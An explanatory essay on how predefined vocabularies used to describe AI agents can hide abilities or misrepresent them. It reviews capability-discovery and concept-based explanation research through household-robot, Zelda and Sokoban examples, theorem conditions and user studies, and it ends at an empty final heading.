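# What a fixed human vocabulary misses in descriptions of AI agents

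## How a fixed vocabulary can hide an ability

An AI agent is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. People who build, test or oversee agents have to describe what each one can do, and they usually use terms chosen beforehand, such as the yes-or-no facts in a planning program, the named concepts in an explanation, or the categories on a test form. A fixed list of terms keeps descriptions short and easy to compare, but it can hide an ability that it has no word for. Computer scientists wrote about this problem in the early 1980s, and it has returned with systems that learn their own internal concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) think people will have to coin new words for these concepts.

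### States, predicates and descriptions

Most of the basic terms come from planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions. A state is the agent's complete situation at one moment, which for a robot may mean every camera pixel and joint angle. A predicate is a property or relation that is either true or false, such as "the door is closed" or "the mug is on the table". The vocabulary is the set of predicates, concepts or categories that a description may use.

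*From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) defines a symbol as a name for a test and for the set of states that pass it. The name "at table 13" gets its meaning from code that checks whether the robot is close enough to that table. A designer chooses how close is close enough, and whether to draw that line at all, because the pixels determine neither.

An abstraction is the map from states to descriptions. It runs every test on a state and keeps only the answers, so several states can end up with one description. Each added fact at most doubles the number of possible descriptions, which gives a ceiling of 2ⁿ for n facts, however many states the agent has. Take a robot with a billion states:

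| Yes-or-no facts (n) | Most descriptions possible (2ⁿ) | States sharing a description, on average, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 500,000,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 250,000,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 977,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 954 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 1 |

The real number of descriptions is often lower because some combinations of facts never occur (a mug cannot be in the cupboard and on the table at once). If all thirty facts are about the cutlery, two states that differ only in the curtains get the same description, even though thirty facts could in principle give every state its own.

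Most of this sharing is intended. Konidaris and colleagues imagine a robot that must fetch a key and open a lock, first on a small grid, then on a large one, then as a physical machine with a full set of sensors. Once the robot has skills for approaching, grasping and unlocking, it can plan in all three settings with the same four facts: whether it is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open.

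The problem begins with aliasing, in which two states that differ in an important way get the same description. *Lateralization in Agents' Decision Making* (2023) gives the example of two places in a maze that look identical to the agent but require different moves. A vocabulary gap is a difference of this kind that affects what the agent does or can do and that the vocabulary cannot usefully express.

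*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) gives a short proof of a lower bound on the worst-case prediction error when two states share a description. Suppose an action moves a mug 40 centimetres in one state and not at all in the other. Any single prediction based on the description will be wrong by at least 20 centimetres in one of the states, though the average error can be small if one state is rare. A shared description can still be enough for choosing an action. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that a rule can pick a valid action from the description alone exactly when, for each description, at least one action is valid in every state it covers. For example, if a two-handed grip works whichever way a mug's handle points, a robot can be told to use that grip without a word for the handle's direction.

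### Four kinds of gap in one household

The makers of a household robot might describe it in terms of where objects are, which doors are closed, which light switches are up and whether a room is tidy.

The robot can wipe a sticky table, but doing so leaves the table, the mugs and the doors where they were. The description therefore does not change, and the action appears in the log to have done nothing. This gap is *no visible effect*. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case. In its system, a robot tries out its skills, and a large AI model is then prompted to propose predicates that account for the results. The system mostly finds new predicates by looking at actions that failed when the current description implied success. One of the robot's skills was spreading peanut butter, and no other skill depended on whether it had done so, so no later failure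 could expose the missing predicate. The system needed a separate rule for such cases, which looks for a successful and a failed run of the same skill with identical recorded changes.

The robot can pick up the mug when the handle faces outward but not when it faces the wall, and its makers record only the mug's location. The handle's direction is a *missing condition*. Without it, the log shows the same action, under the same description, working on some days and failing on others. An observer would record a success rate of perhaps 60 percent and mistake a dependable skill for an unreliable one.

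In *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, Srivastava, Russell and Pinto (2015) describe a robot emptying a dishwasher. Its model records the grid position of every dish but not exact shapes and angles, so the plan that is best in the model may send the arm towards a plate that a spatula is blocking. They also take an exact model of a robot moving blocks and delete one predicate, "the block is in the gripper". The action "place" then has two possible outcomes, because it moves the block only if the robot is holding it, and the model no longer records whether it is. They prove that a deterministic model stays deterministic if the deletions spare every predicate on which an action's effect depends. Apparent randomness is therefore good evidence of a missing condition in a world without chance, but weaker evidence for real robots, whose motors slip.

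In the sticky table and mug examples, the description loses information that no rearrangement of its existing terms can recover. Logicians show that a word cannot be defined from other words by finding two situations that agree on all the others and differ on that one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* gives an example from abelian groups, which are collections of things that can be added and subtracted much like whole numbers. "Minus" (the operation that turns x into −x) is definable from "plus" and zero, but "plus" is not definable from "minus" and zero, because two groups can have the same "minus" and zero and still add differently. Similarly, a clean table and a sticky one that match in every recorded fact show that "sticky" cannot be defined from those facts.

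No such pair exists for the stairwell light. The house has six landings with a switch on each, and flipping any switch turns the light on or off. Say the light is on when an odd number of switches are up. The robot can turn the light off whenever it is on, and otherwise leaves the switches alone. The makers record all six switch positions but have no term for "the light is on". The six positions determine whether the light is on, but listing the robot's rule case by case takes 32 cases, one for every arrangement with an odd number of switches up. With ten switches, it would take 512. A reader of the log would see the robot flip a switch in some arrangements and not in others, and could easily miss the pattern.

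This is a case of *no short description*, where the vocabulary can express something but not briefly. Adding the term "the light is on" fixes it in one line. A grammar that allowed counting would also fix it, because the length of a description depends on how a language lets people combine terms as well as on the terms themselves. Konidaris and colleagues make a similar point about two standard planning languages, one with variables and one without. Both can express the same things, but descriptions in the language with variables may be exponentially shorter.

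The last example is "tidy". The makers trained their test for it on photographs, and the test came to respond to bare floors. When the robot pushes the toys under the sofa, the log reads "tidy". The vocabulary has a short word here, but the test for it detects something other than what people mean by the word. This error of meaning is an *ill-fitting word*. Readers credit the robot with tidying and overlook its actual skill, which is getting things out of the camera's view. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, warn that learned tests for concepts will be noisy at best, and see little reason to expect the abstractions a machine forms for itself to match human ones. In the extreme case, called ontology mismatch, human and machine divide the world into different objects and properties. An ill-fitting word is probably the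 hardest of the four to notice, because the log contains no blank or odd success rate to alert readers.

### Untested is different from undescribable

An ability counts as a gap in the vocabulary only if the agent exercised it, somebody recorded it, and the terms could not describe it. The robot may also be able to carry a mug up a ladder to the attic, but that ability is missing from the log only because nobody has asked for it. The vocabulary already covers "the mug is in the attic", so a single successful trial would put the ability on record. The robot could wipe the table a hundred times, however, and every log entry would be empty because the vocabulary cannot describe wiping.

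A reader may not be able to tell from the log alone which of the two is the case. *Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (2026) describes a related problem with the Semantic Web, a long-running effort to publish facts in standard machine-readable terms. Under its rules, a missing statement is not evidence of anything, so a program cannot tell whether the statement is false or was just never recorded.

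SkillWrapper uses one component to test untried abilities and another to add terms for abilities that its vocabulary can't describe. The first chooses what the robot should try next, favouring pairs of skills that it has seldom used in succession. The second adds a predicate only when the recorded runs conflict with the current model. The second depends heavily on the first. When Yang and colleagues had the robot try skills at random and left the second component unchanged, the share of easy kitchen problems solved fell from 74 percent to 4 percent. Presumably the random trials seldom produced the matched successes and failures that show a term is missing.

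### Odd powers of cosine

*Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) is an early description of this problem in programs that learn from examples. A trainer labels each example as belonging to a concept or not, and the learner must find a rule that also covers cases it has not seen. It can consider only rules its language can express. Utgoff and Mitchell wrote that if this language is fixed and unsuitable, "the new concept may be impossible to describe (and therefore to learn)".

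In Utgoff and Mitchell's worked example, a program has to learn when a certain method of integration applies. Given cos⁷x, the method splits off one cosine, rewrites the remaining cos⁶x as (1 − sin²x)³ and substitutes u = sin x, leaving an easy polynomial. The method also works for cos⁵x, but it fails for an even power, where no cosine is left over for the substitution. The program's language had terms for real numbers and integers but none for odd integers, so no description in it fitted both the two successes and an even power given as a counterexample. Utgoff and Mitchell treat this as proof that the language is inadequate, provided the trainer labelled the examples correctly.

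One repair is to join old terms together, such as "the exponent is 5 or 7", which fits every example so far but fails for cos⁹x. The other is to ask why the method worked. Tracing the solution backwards from the polynomial, step by step, shows that (c − 1)/2 must be an integer, where c is the exponent, so c must be odd. Utgoff and Mitchell concluded that combining existing terms sometimes suffices but is unlikely to produce radically new ones like "odd integer". They had worked the case by hand. Utgoff (1983), in *Adjusting Bias in Concept Learning*, reported on an implemented program, and later work on logic learners addressed the same task under the name of predicate invention.

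A person describing an agent has much the same problem as that learner. Someone who watched the integration program but had only the terms "integer" and "real number" could not have said when it used the method either.

### The case for a fixed vocabulary

Utgoff and Mitchell wanted some limits on the language, because a learner needs them to learn at all. They used the word "bias" for anything that steers a learner towards some rules over others, and pointed out that a learner with no bias does no better than random guessing on new examples.

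People need a restricted vocabulary because, without shared words, they and machines would have to exchange raw data such as video or motion tracks, which Kambhampati and colleagues say would impose an intolerable mental load. Even basketball players, whose skill is mostly physical, have named their moves. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) finds that people come to prefer symbols to pointing because symbols are compact and easier for the listener.

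Fixed terms also make agents comparable. *Capability Internet* (2026), a design for a network of autonomous agents, gives every capability a standard description of its inputs, preconditions and effects, using predicates set for each field of work. Several providers can meet the same description, so a task can switch providers without changing its requirements. This would be hard if each provider described itself in its own words. A fixed term with a public test can also be checked, because two inspectors who disagree can run the test again. Srivastava and colleagues credit the standard planning languages with "immense advances", even though their subject is how models written in those languages go wrong.

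A well-chosen list can also outperform an automatically invented one. Planning with predicates and action rules that an expert wrote by hand solved 58 percent of the hard problems in the SkillWrapper kitchen, compared with 40 percent for those the system invented. The simulator's built-in predicates identify every simulated state unambiguously, but planning with them solved only 22 percent, with wide variation between runs.

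Every description leaves something out. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez showed in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning* (2014) that an agent planning with high-level actions needs symbols for what each action requires and what it changes, and no others. Such an agent doesn't need a symbol for the colour of a mug unless some action depends on it. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026) likewise defines a complete vocabulary relative to a class of descriptions that somebody wants to build. It adds that even when a complete vocabulary exists, it may be impossible to determine in advance which of its terms will be needed. An omission is therefore a fault only relative to a use, and anyone who criticises a vocabulary as incomplete should give an example of a missing distinction that matters for that use.

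Kambhampati and colleagues support shared symbols but expect the initial list to be incomplete in most cases. *Beyond Recall* (2026), which describes a system that extracts facts about a person from text, started with 30 predicates and ended with 46. Six of the additions, including "loves" and "hates", restored distinctions that the first list had collapsed. Another eight covered relationships, which had made up only 0.8 percent of the extracted facts, while the developers were aiming for 3 to 5 percent. They could see this shortfall only because they had an expectation that didn't come from the list.

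## A game-playing agent described in its users' words

The vocabulary for describing an agent can come from the people who will read the description. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2022) presents an algorithm that takes this approach. It needs an agent, a simulator for the agent to act in, and a list of predicates that the user understands, each with a program that checks whether the predicate is true of a given simulator state. The agent may work in any way internally. The algorithm returns a list of things the agent can do, with the conditions each one requires and the changes it makes, in the user's words.

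The main example is a small game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*. A hero called Link moves around a grid and has to defeat a monster, Ganon, and pick up a key, in either order, before leaving through a door. The agent controls Link with buttons. Four make him turn or walk, and a fifth makes him pick up the key or attack Ganon.

A user can learn little about what the agent can achieve from a list of buttons, because that depends on how the agent plans or learns which buttons to press. Verma and colleagues therefore call a single button press an action, and use "capability" only for something the agent can bring about by pressing many buttons, such as defeating Ganon.

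The user's vocabulary for this game has seven predicates. Three describe the grid: which object is at a location, whether the location has a wall, and whether it is clear. The other four record whether Link has the key, whether he has escaped, whether Ganon is alive, and whether Link is in a cell next to Ganon, the key or the door.

### From button presses to capabilities

The algorithm first gives the agent random tasks, each with a starting state and a target state, and records every simulator state the agent passes through. It then evaluates the user's predicates on each recorded state, which turns the recording into a sequence of descriptions. Many neighbouring descriptions are identical because the simulator tracks details that the predicates don't cover. The algorithm keeps only one description from each run of identical ones.

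Each change that remains becomes a candidate capability. If "Ganon is alive" is in one description and missing from the next, the candidate's effects include "Ganon is not alive". The recording also begins to narrow down the preconditions, because a capability cannot require a fact to be false if that fact was true just before the change.

At this stage a candidate is about particular things, such as Link in cell 6 and Ganon in cell 5. The algorithm replaces these names with variables and merges candidates that then match, so that one description covers a fight anywhere on the grid. The finished description of this capability has four preconditions and four effects:

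| Before | After |
|---|---|
| The monster is alive | The monster is not alive |
| The monster is in cell 2 | The monster is not in cell 2 |
| The player is next to the monster | The player is not next to the monster |
| The player is in cell 1 | Cell 2 is clear |

The algorithm labels this "c4". People supply the name "defeat Ganon" when they read it.

### Questions for the agent

Descriptions based only on recordings are incomplete. If Link carried the key in every recorded fight, the recordings don't show whether he needed it. An effect can also go unnoticed if it was already true before the capability began.

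The algorithm settles such points by going through every combination of a predicate and a capability, once for the preconditions and once for the effects. In a precondition, the fact may have to be true, have to be false, or not matter. The algorithm takes two of these three possibilities and searches for a test whose result would depend on which one is correct, using a planning method from the same researchers' earlier work.

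The agent can't interpret the user's words, so the algorithm converts the test into a series of simulator states and has the agent try to get from each one to the next. For example, to check whether c4 requires Ganon to be alive or dead, the algorithm places Link next to a living Ganon and sets the same scene without Ganon as the target. The agent reaches the target, which rules out "must be dead".

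Each of these tests concerns a predicate on the user's list, so the questioning can correct a wrong guess about a listed fact but never covers facts missing from the list.

### Turning on the spot

The algorithm can miss abilities because it deletes repeated descriptions. If the description stays the same while the agent does something, there is no change left to become a candidate. Longer recordings don't help, since the algorithm deletes the same thing each time.

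An appendix to the paper contains a real example. None of the four games that Verma and colleagues used has a predicate for which way the player is facing. If Link is facing left and the agent presses the "up" button, he turns to face up but stays in the same cell, so the simulator state changes without any change in the description. The direction matters because the attack button defeats Ganon only if Link is facing him, and c4 omits this condition.

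This omission does little harm. Link can turn at any time, and a competent agent will turn him before attacking, so a user who reads c4 and asks for Ganon's defeat will get it. Deleting turns also keeps the list short. But the algorithm cannot distinguish a trivial turn from an ability the user would want to know about, since both appear as a repeated description.

Verma and colleagues also acknowledge that a user's predicates can be inaccurate. Their example is a test for "block a is on block b" that checks whether a is higher than b and directly in line with it. A block two places up in the same stack would also pass. The word "on" doesn't fit that case, but the algorithm would use it in its descriptions anyway, because it treats the test as the word's definition.

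### What the four theorems guarantee

The paper proves four theorems about the algorithm, all of which assume a deterministic world, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. The first two also explicitly assume that the agent can observe the whole state and that the rules stay fixed. The paper assumes local connectivity throughout, meaning that if two simulator states share a description, some sequence of actions leads from either one to the other. States that differ only in the direction Link faces satisfy this condition, because he can always turn and turn back.

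In words, the theorems are:

1. The learned capabilities account for every change of description in the recordings.
2. The descriptions are as detailed as the evidence allows. Adding another precondition or effect would contradict something that an agent with the same recordings could do.
3. Whenever a description meets a capability's preconditions, the agent has some sequence of actions that produces the effects, whichever simulator state lies behind the description.
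4. With an endless supply of random recordings, in which each capability has some chance of appearing, the algorithm finds every capability that the predicates can express, with probability 1.

The third and fourth theorems explicitly require that the predicates can express a deterministic model of the agent. The proof of the first theorem also relies on this condition, although the theorem's statement omits it.

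The fourth theorem, the completeness result, covers only abilities that change the description. Its proof depends on there being finitely many predicates and objects, and so finitely many possible changes of description. Endless random recordings will eventually include each of these changes. Turning never changes the description, so the theorem would still hold for an agent with a hundred more abilities like it.

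Verma and colleagues conclude that their approach works even when the user's vocabulary is imprecise and "cannot directly express the agent's capabilities". Verma (2024) repeats the claim in *Data Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Black-Box Taskable AI Systems*, a summary of his dissertation. The claim is reasonable if it means that the user needs no words for pixels, buttons or the direction Link faces. Extending it to any incomplete vocabulary would be too strong, because the theorems require one that can express the agent's behavior at the user's level of detail.

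### The same game without words for the key

In a hypothetical version of the Zelda game, which Verma and colleagues did not test, the list is incomplete because it has no predicates for whether Link has the key, where the key is, or whether he is next to it.

The word "clear" still gives the key away. A cell is clear only if it contains no object, so when Link picks up the key, a cell with nothing recorded in it suddenly becomes clear. On a single map, "that cell is clear" could even stand in for "Link has the key", though it would stop working on the next map, where the key is somewhere else. To remove the key completely, the test for "clear" has to ignore it as well. The descriptions then change as follows:

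| Event in the game | Change with the full vocabulary | Change without words for the key |
|---|---|---|
| Link turns on the spot | None | None |
| Link defeats Ganon | Ganon is not alive; his cell is clear | The same |
| Link picks up the key | Link has the key; its cell is clear | None |
| Link opens the door with the key | Link has escaped | The same |
| Link tries the door without the key | None | None |

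Picking up the key now has no visible effect. The agent picks up the key in every game it wins, but the algorithm deletes this capability every time, so the final list doesn't include it.

The description of opening the door is now missing a condition. Suppose Ganon is dead and Link is standing next to the door. The description is the same whether Link has the key or the key is still on the floor, but he can open the door and leave only in the first case.

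The answer to a test question would also depend on how the agent works. If the key is on the floor, an agent that always walks straight to the door fails. An agent that searches for a solution may fetch the key and open the door, and the algorithm would record only that it reached the target. The result then wouldn't show that the agent needed the key. If the key is behind a wall, the searching agent fails too.

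Two of the theorems' conditions no longer hold. Local connectivity fails because Link can't put the key down, so once he has it he can't return to the state where it was on the floor. The predicates also can't express a deterministic model of the door, since it opens in one state and stays shut in another with the same description.

The algorithm has no test for an incomplete concept list, though some explanation systems do. It could even identify the wrong fact as a precondition. Suppose it is checking whether an irrelevant fact must be true before the door will open. It chooses a starting state in which that fact is false, and the key happens to be on the floor. If the agent fails to open the door, the algorithm rejects the correct answer, "doesn't matter", and keeps "must be true". The user would then see a false precondition with nothing to distinguish it from the real ones.

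### The experiments and the user study

Verma and colleagues tested the algorithm on four grid games, with six to eight predicates each. One was the Zelda game. In the other three, the player cooks pasta by combining ingredients in the right order, pushes blocks into holes to reach a piece of cheese, or assembles a snowman from three pieces. In each game they tested search agents, which looked for a path to the target with a standard method called A*, and policy agents, which followed rules the researchers had written by hand.

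Larger grids required more questions in all four games. Policy agents needed more questions than search agents in almost every case, because many tests required a route that the agent's rules did not follow. However, they answered each question faster because they did not have to search. These results measure how many questions the method needs and how quickly agents answer them. The paper's case for the correctness of the descriptions rests on its theorems, and therefore depends on the theorems' conditions.

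In a separate study, Verma and colleagues tested whether people could use the descriptions. They recruited 108 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and randomly divided them into two groups of 54. Everyone read the rules of the Zelda game. One group then read what each button does, while the other read the six capabilities the algorithm had learned: going next to Ganon, going next to the key, going next to the door, defeating Ganon, picking up the key, and opening the door.

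Each participant answered five questions. A question showed two pictures of the game and asked how to get from the first to the second. The first group chose between sequences of buttons, and the second between sequences of capabilities. The researchers discarded 23 responses after quality checks and analysed 41 from the button group and 43 from the capability group. (These numbers add up to 107, one fewer than they recruited.)

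The capability group was faster on all five questions (p < 0.05 for each) and gave more correct answers. The paper reports a significance test for the times but not for the accuracy. The group may have been faster partly because it had shorter answers to read, since one of the button sequences was thirteen presses long.

The 43 people in the capability group also matched each description to one of eight short phrases. All of them chose the right phrase for four of the six capabilities, 91 percent did for going next to the door, and 84 percent did for picking up the key. The other 16 percent thought Link was breaking the key.

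This is decent evidence that people find the descriptions easier to use than a list of buttons. It doesn't show whether a reader would notice a missing capability, because the six on the list are enough to win the game. Neither the experiments nor the user study tested a vocabulary with a needed predicate deliberately removed. All the vocabularies lacked the direction the player was facing, but the method can tolerate that kind of omission.

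### When outcomes have probabilities

The game without words for the key would violate the deterministic algorithm's assumptions. Later versions from the same group allow a capability to have several possible outcomes, each with a probability. This suits real robots much better, but it also means that the effect of a condition missing from the vocabulary can be mistaken for chance.

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) introduced a method called QACE. The predicates again come from the user's vocabulary, but the agent must come with a list naming its capabilities. QACE then learns the conditions each capability requires and the effects it has. In an illustrative description of a café robot, the command to pick up an item succeeds with probability 0.7, drains the battery with probability 0.2 and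 changes nothing with probability 0.1. QACE estimates these probabilities by counting how often each outcome occurs.

Its theorems cover incomplete vocabularies more explicitly than the earlier ones. If the list contains only some of the predicates needed to express the agent's true model, QACE is still sound, meaning that it predicts only changes that are possible. Completeness and the proof that its probabilities become correct both require the full list. Soundness is a weak assurance here. Without words for the key, "Link may escape through the door" is a sound prediction, but it doesn't tell a user when he will escape.

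In the café robot experiment, QACE learned an accurate model using only a subset of the predicates available from the robot's planning system. This was the closest the group came to testing a reduced vocabulary, but they did not compare the subset with the full set, so the result does not show whether the omitted predicates mattered.

*Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity*, a 2023 workshop paper by Verma, Karia and colleagues, returns to discovering capabilities without being given their names. In its sample description of "defeat Ganon", Link wins with probability 0.7, dies with probability 0.2 and achieves nothing with probability 0.1. The method merges candidate capabilities when it classifies them as different chance outcomes of the same one. This is sensible if the outcomes really differ by chance, but if an unrecorded fact determines which one occurs, merging presents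 two predictable results as one unpredictable capability.

*Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) presents the most recent version, PCML. It handles agents controlled by language models and can learn conditions that contain "or". PCML keeps a cautious model of the agent, which covers only observed situations, and an optimistic one, which extends to unobserved situations. It then searches for tests on which the two models make different predictions. Like the original algorithm, it finds only capabilities that change the description, and its convergence theorems assume that the predicates can express the agent's true model.

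PCML found surprising behavior in an agent run by the language model GPT-4.1-mini, which had to cross a small grid with locked doors. On its way to the northwest quadrant, the agent would pick up a key it didn't need and open a door it had no reason to open. The vocabulary had words for these side effects, even though nobody had thought to ask about them.

PCML's method of counting implies that it would represent a missing condition as a probability. Take the agent that walks straight to the door, and suppose that the vocabulary again has no words for the key. PCML runs each test 25 times. The agent escapes every time when it starts with the key in hand, and never when the key starts on the floor. PCML stores only the descriptions, which are identical, so it combines the two sets of runs and reports a 50 percent chance of escape. If three tests started with the key for every one that started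 without it, the figure would be 75 percent. Collecting more data would make the figure more precise, but it would still depend on the mix of starting states.

Comparing the two models would not expose the mistake either. Both are built from the same descriptions, so they can match completely while the key is missing from both. The accuracy score would not reveal the missing key, because it compares the learned model with fresh runs of the agent after translating those runs into the same predicates.

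Bramblett and colleagues report what looks like a real case. A simulated robot arm, whose controller uses a language model, put a green block on a yellow one in only about 6 percent of attempts and picked up the whole tower in about 40 percent. The researchers explain that the robot's vision system often mistakes the yellow block for the green one when the two are close together. A user who knew this could move the blocks apart first, but the researchers' summary of the learned capability lists the percentages without any condition about distance.

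The grid-crossing agent's vocabulary records only which quadrant of a 7-by-7 grid the agent and the key are in, and each quadrant covers about a dozen cells. From the northwest quadrant, the agent gets the blue key 80 percent of the time. The failures may all come from the language model's inconsistency, or the agent may succeed reliably from some cells and fail from others.

The simulator could help settle this, because PCML can return it to any earlier state. Researchers could group the results by starting state and check whether outcomes vary between repeated runs from the same state or only between different states. If a door really opened at random half the time, the chance of 25 successes in a row from one state would be about 1 in 34 million. If an action always succeeded from one state and always failed from another with the same description, that would be strong evidence of a missing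 predicate, though it would not reveal which one.

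## An explainer that reports when its concepts run out

If a user's list has no word for the key, the capability-discovery algorithm leaves the key out without warning. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes an explanation system that can sometimes detect that a word is missing. Users ask it why an agent did one thing when they expected another. They supply a list of concepts, each with a classifier, a program trained on examples to determine whether the concept is true in a given state. The agent can work in any way internally, as long as the system can try out actions in the agent's model of the task.

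The main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player climbs through rooms full of traps. The agent plans to go down to the lowest floor, jump over a skull and fetch a key, at a total cost of 20. A user might ask why it doesn't walk left through the skull, which would fail, or attack the skull, which would work but cost at least 500. The researchers added the attack to the game for this example. The system needs a different kind of answer for each question.

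### Striking out candidates

When an action fails, the system looks for a missing precondition. Its first candidates are all the concepts absent from the state where the action failed. It then takes short random walks from states in the two plans and tries the action in the states it reaches. Whenever the action succeeds, the system rules out every candidate absent from that state, because the action worked without them.

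In this made-up run for "move left", four concepts were absent at the point of failure:

| State where moving left works | No skull to the left | Next to a ladder | Holding the key | On the top platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | Present | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Second sample | Present | Absent | Present | Absent |

The first sample rules out the key and the top platform, and the second rules out the ladder. Only "no skull to the left" remains, so the system reports that moving left failed because that condition was false.

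If the user had never supplied that concept, the same two samples would have ruled out the other three and left the list empty. An empty list means that no single concept the user supplied explains the failure, so the system reports that the user's set of concepts is incomplete. Earlier programs also learned preconditions by elimination, but according to Sreedharan and colleagues, they did not allow for missing concepts.

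*Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book from the same research group, adds that the search can stop when one candidate remains if the list is guaranteed to be complete. Without that guarantee, the search has to continue, since the next sample might rule out the last candidate too.

### The search for costs

If the user's plan works but costs too much, the system looks for concepts that guarantee a minimum cost for each step. It estimates this minimum as the action's lowest cost in any sampled state where all those concepts are true. For example, knowing that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500 is enough to reject the attack.

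The search allows one concept per step at first, then two, and so on. It stops when the minimum costs add up to more than the cost of the agent's own plan. If the total is still not higher once the search can use every concept on the list, it reports that the list is incomplete.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested this search on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. In one variant, pushing the box in a pink region has a cost of 10 instead of 1. Suppose the user has no word for the pink region and its cells have the same descriptions as ordinary ones. The minimum cost of a push is then 1 under any description, and the search should end with the signal that its concepts have run out. But if the sampled pushes that match some set of concepts all happen to have a cost of 10, the system will report 10 as the minimum. This becomes more likely as the search allows more concepts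 per step, because fewer sampled states match a longer description.

### How confidence is computed

A concept that is present in every sampled success may be a precondition, or it may just be common. The system weighs the two possibilities using Bayes' rule. A real precondition has to be present in every success. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that any other concept is present in successes as often as in states generally, which is some share *p*. Each success with the concept present therefore multiplies the odds that it is a precondition by 1/*p*. Starting from even odds, and assuming perfect classifiers and independent samples, the confidence after *n* successes is 1/(1 + *p*ⁿ):

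| Share of all states with the concept | After 10 successes | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 74% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 53% | 73% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 53% | 62% |

The calculation for costs is similar. It asks how often the action would cost that much in a randomly chosen state.

### False reassurance

An irrelevant concept survives if it is present in every sampled success. Suppose the player is hanging from a rope when an action fails, but the failure has nothing to do with the rope and the user has no word for the real cause. "Not on a rope" is false at that moment, so it becomes a candidate. If it is true in 99.9 percent of states, it has a 61 percent chance of surviving 500 successes. The system would then report the rope as the cause, without indicating that the list of concepts is incomplete.

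A confidence threshold doesn't solve this. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the system assigned a confidence barely above 50 percent to three correct explanations, because they also involved common concepts. The irrelevant rope would get 62 percent, so any threshold high enough to exclude it would also exclude those three.

Confidence can also be high for the wrong concept. The formula allows for a concept being required or present by chance, but not for it accompanying something required. In the Zelda game, no sample from its own map would rule out "that cell is clear", the stand-in for "Link has the key", and it might score well.

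Sreedharan and colleagues checked the assumption about chance in the Sokoban variant where a switch must be on before the player can push the box. For concepts that weren't preconditions, the share of states with the concept differed by at most 1.8 percentage points between successes and states in general. That is reassuring for this vocabulary, but the vocabulary included the word for the switch, and a stand-in is a problem only when the real term is missing.

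### False alarms

The list can also become empty even when no word is missing. Suppose a door opens with either a red key or a blue key, the user has a word for each, and the player tries the door with neither. Both words become candidates. A success with only the red key then strikes out "has the blue key", and a success with only the blue key strikes out "has the red key".

An appendix to *Bridging the Gap* suggests fixing this by adding combinations such as "has the red key or the blue key" as new concepts. A computer can generate these without the user's help, but the 18 concepts in the Sokoban switch test allow about 387 million "or" combinations, counting negated terms. In the experiments, the researchers added only the negation of each concept.

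If every combination of concepts were included, one candidate would always be "differs from the failing state in at least one listed respect". Only a success with exactly the same description as the failure could rule it out, and that would be a case of aliasing. In a deterministic world with perfect classifiers, an empty list of candidates would therefore prove that the vocabulary is inadequate. (Researchers have proved that no general test of this kind exists for the richer languages of logic learners.) But the surviving combination might be far too long to explain anything to a user, which would make it a case of no short description.

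The cost search doesn't have this problem with "or". If either of two conditions raises a step's cost, whichever one is present guarantees the higher cost.

Classifier errors can cause both false alarms and false reassurance. If a classifier overlooks a real precondition in 1 percent of states, strict elimination has less than a 1 percent chance of keeping it through 500 successes. If a classifier detects an irrelevant concept that isn't there, that concept may stay on the list. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, some less accurate classifiers missed correct preconditions, which emptied the list. The researchers therefore switched to a version that lowers a candidate's probability after each apparent absence and removes the candidate only when its probability falls below 1 percent. This version tolerates occasional mistakes, but it depends on good estimates of how often each classifier is wrong.

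### What the experiments tested

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the precondition search on four failed plans in *Montezuma's Revenge* and one in Sokoban, and the cost search on two Sokoban variants. They wrote ten concepts themselves for each of two *Montezuma's Revenge* screens. For Sokoban, graduate students played the two variants and named 25 and 38 concepts, and the researchers kept the 18 and 32 that came up often enough in the game. This filter avoids training classifiers on too few examples, but it could discard a rare concept that matters. The classifiers were more than 99 percent accurate on average.

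The system found the correct explanation in every test, but the necessary concept was always in its vocabulary. The researchers never removed a necessary concept to see whether the signal would appear, so nobody knows how often it would miss a real gap. The only empty lists they report were false alarms caused by classifier errors.

They also ran two kinds of user study with 100 other students. In the first kind, 20 students chose between an explanation that named the missing precondition and one that just showed where the plan had failed. Nineteen preferred the precondition. Another 20 chose between a concept-based explanation of costs and a list of the cost of each step. The number who preferred the concepts is 16 in the paper's main results but 14 in its appendix, and 14 out of 20 would fall just short of significance at the usual 5 percent level (one-sided p = 0.058).

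In the second study, students had three minutes to solve the Sokoban puzzle with the switch. Whenever they tried something impossible, one group saw the missing precondition. The other saw a saliency map, a picture highlighting the parts of the screen that matter most to a trained agent. The researchers discarded 12 of the 60 responses. The 23 students who saw preconditions took 44 seconds and 36 steps on average, compared with 134 seconds and 53 steps for the 25 who saw maps (p = 0.021 for time and 0.038 for steps). The maps highlighted the switch too, so naming the condition seems to help more than highlighting the object involved. Neither study showed participants the explainer's signal that its list of concepts is incomplete.

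### Getting the missing concept

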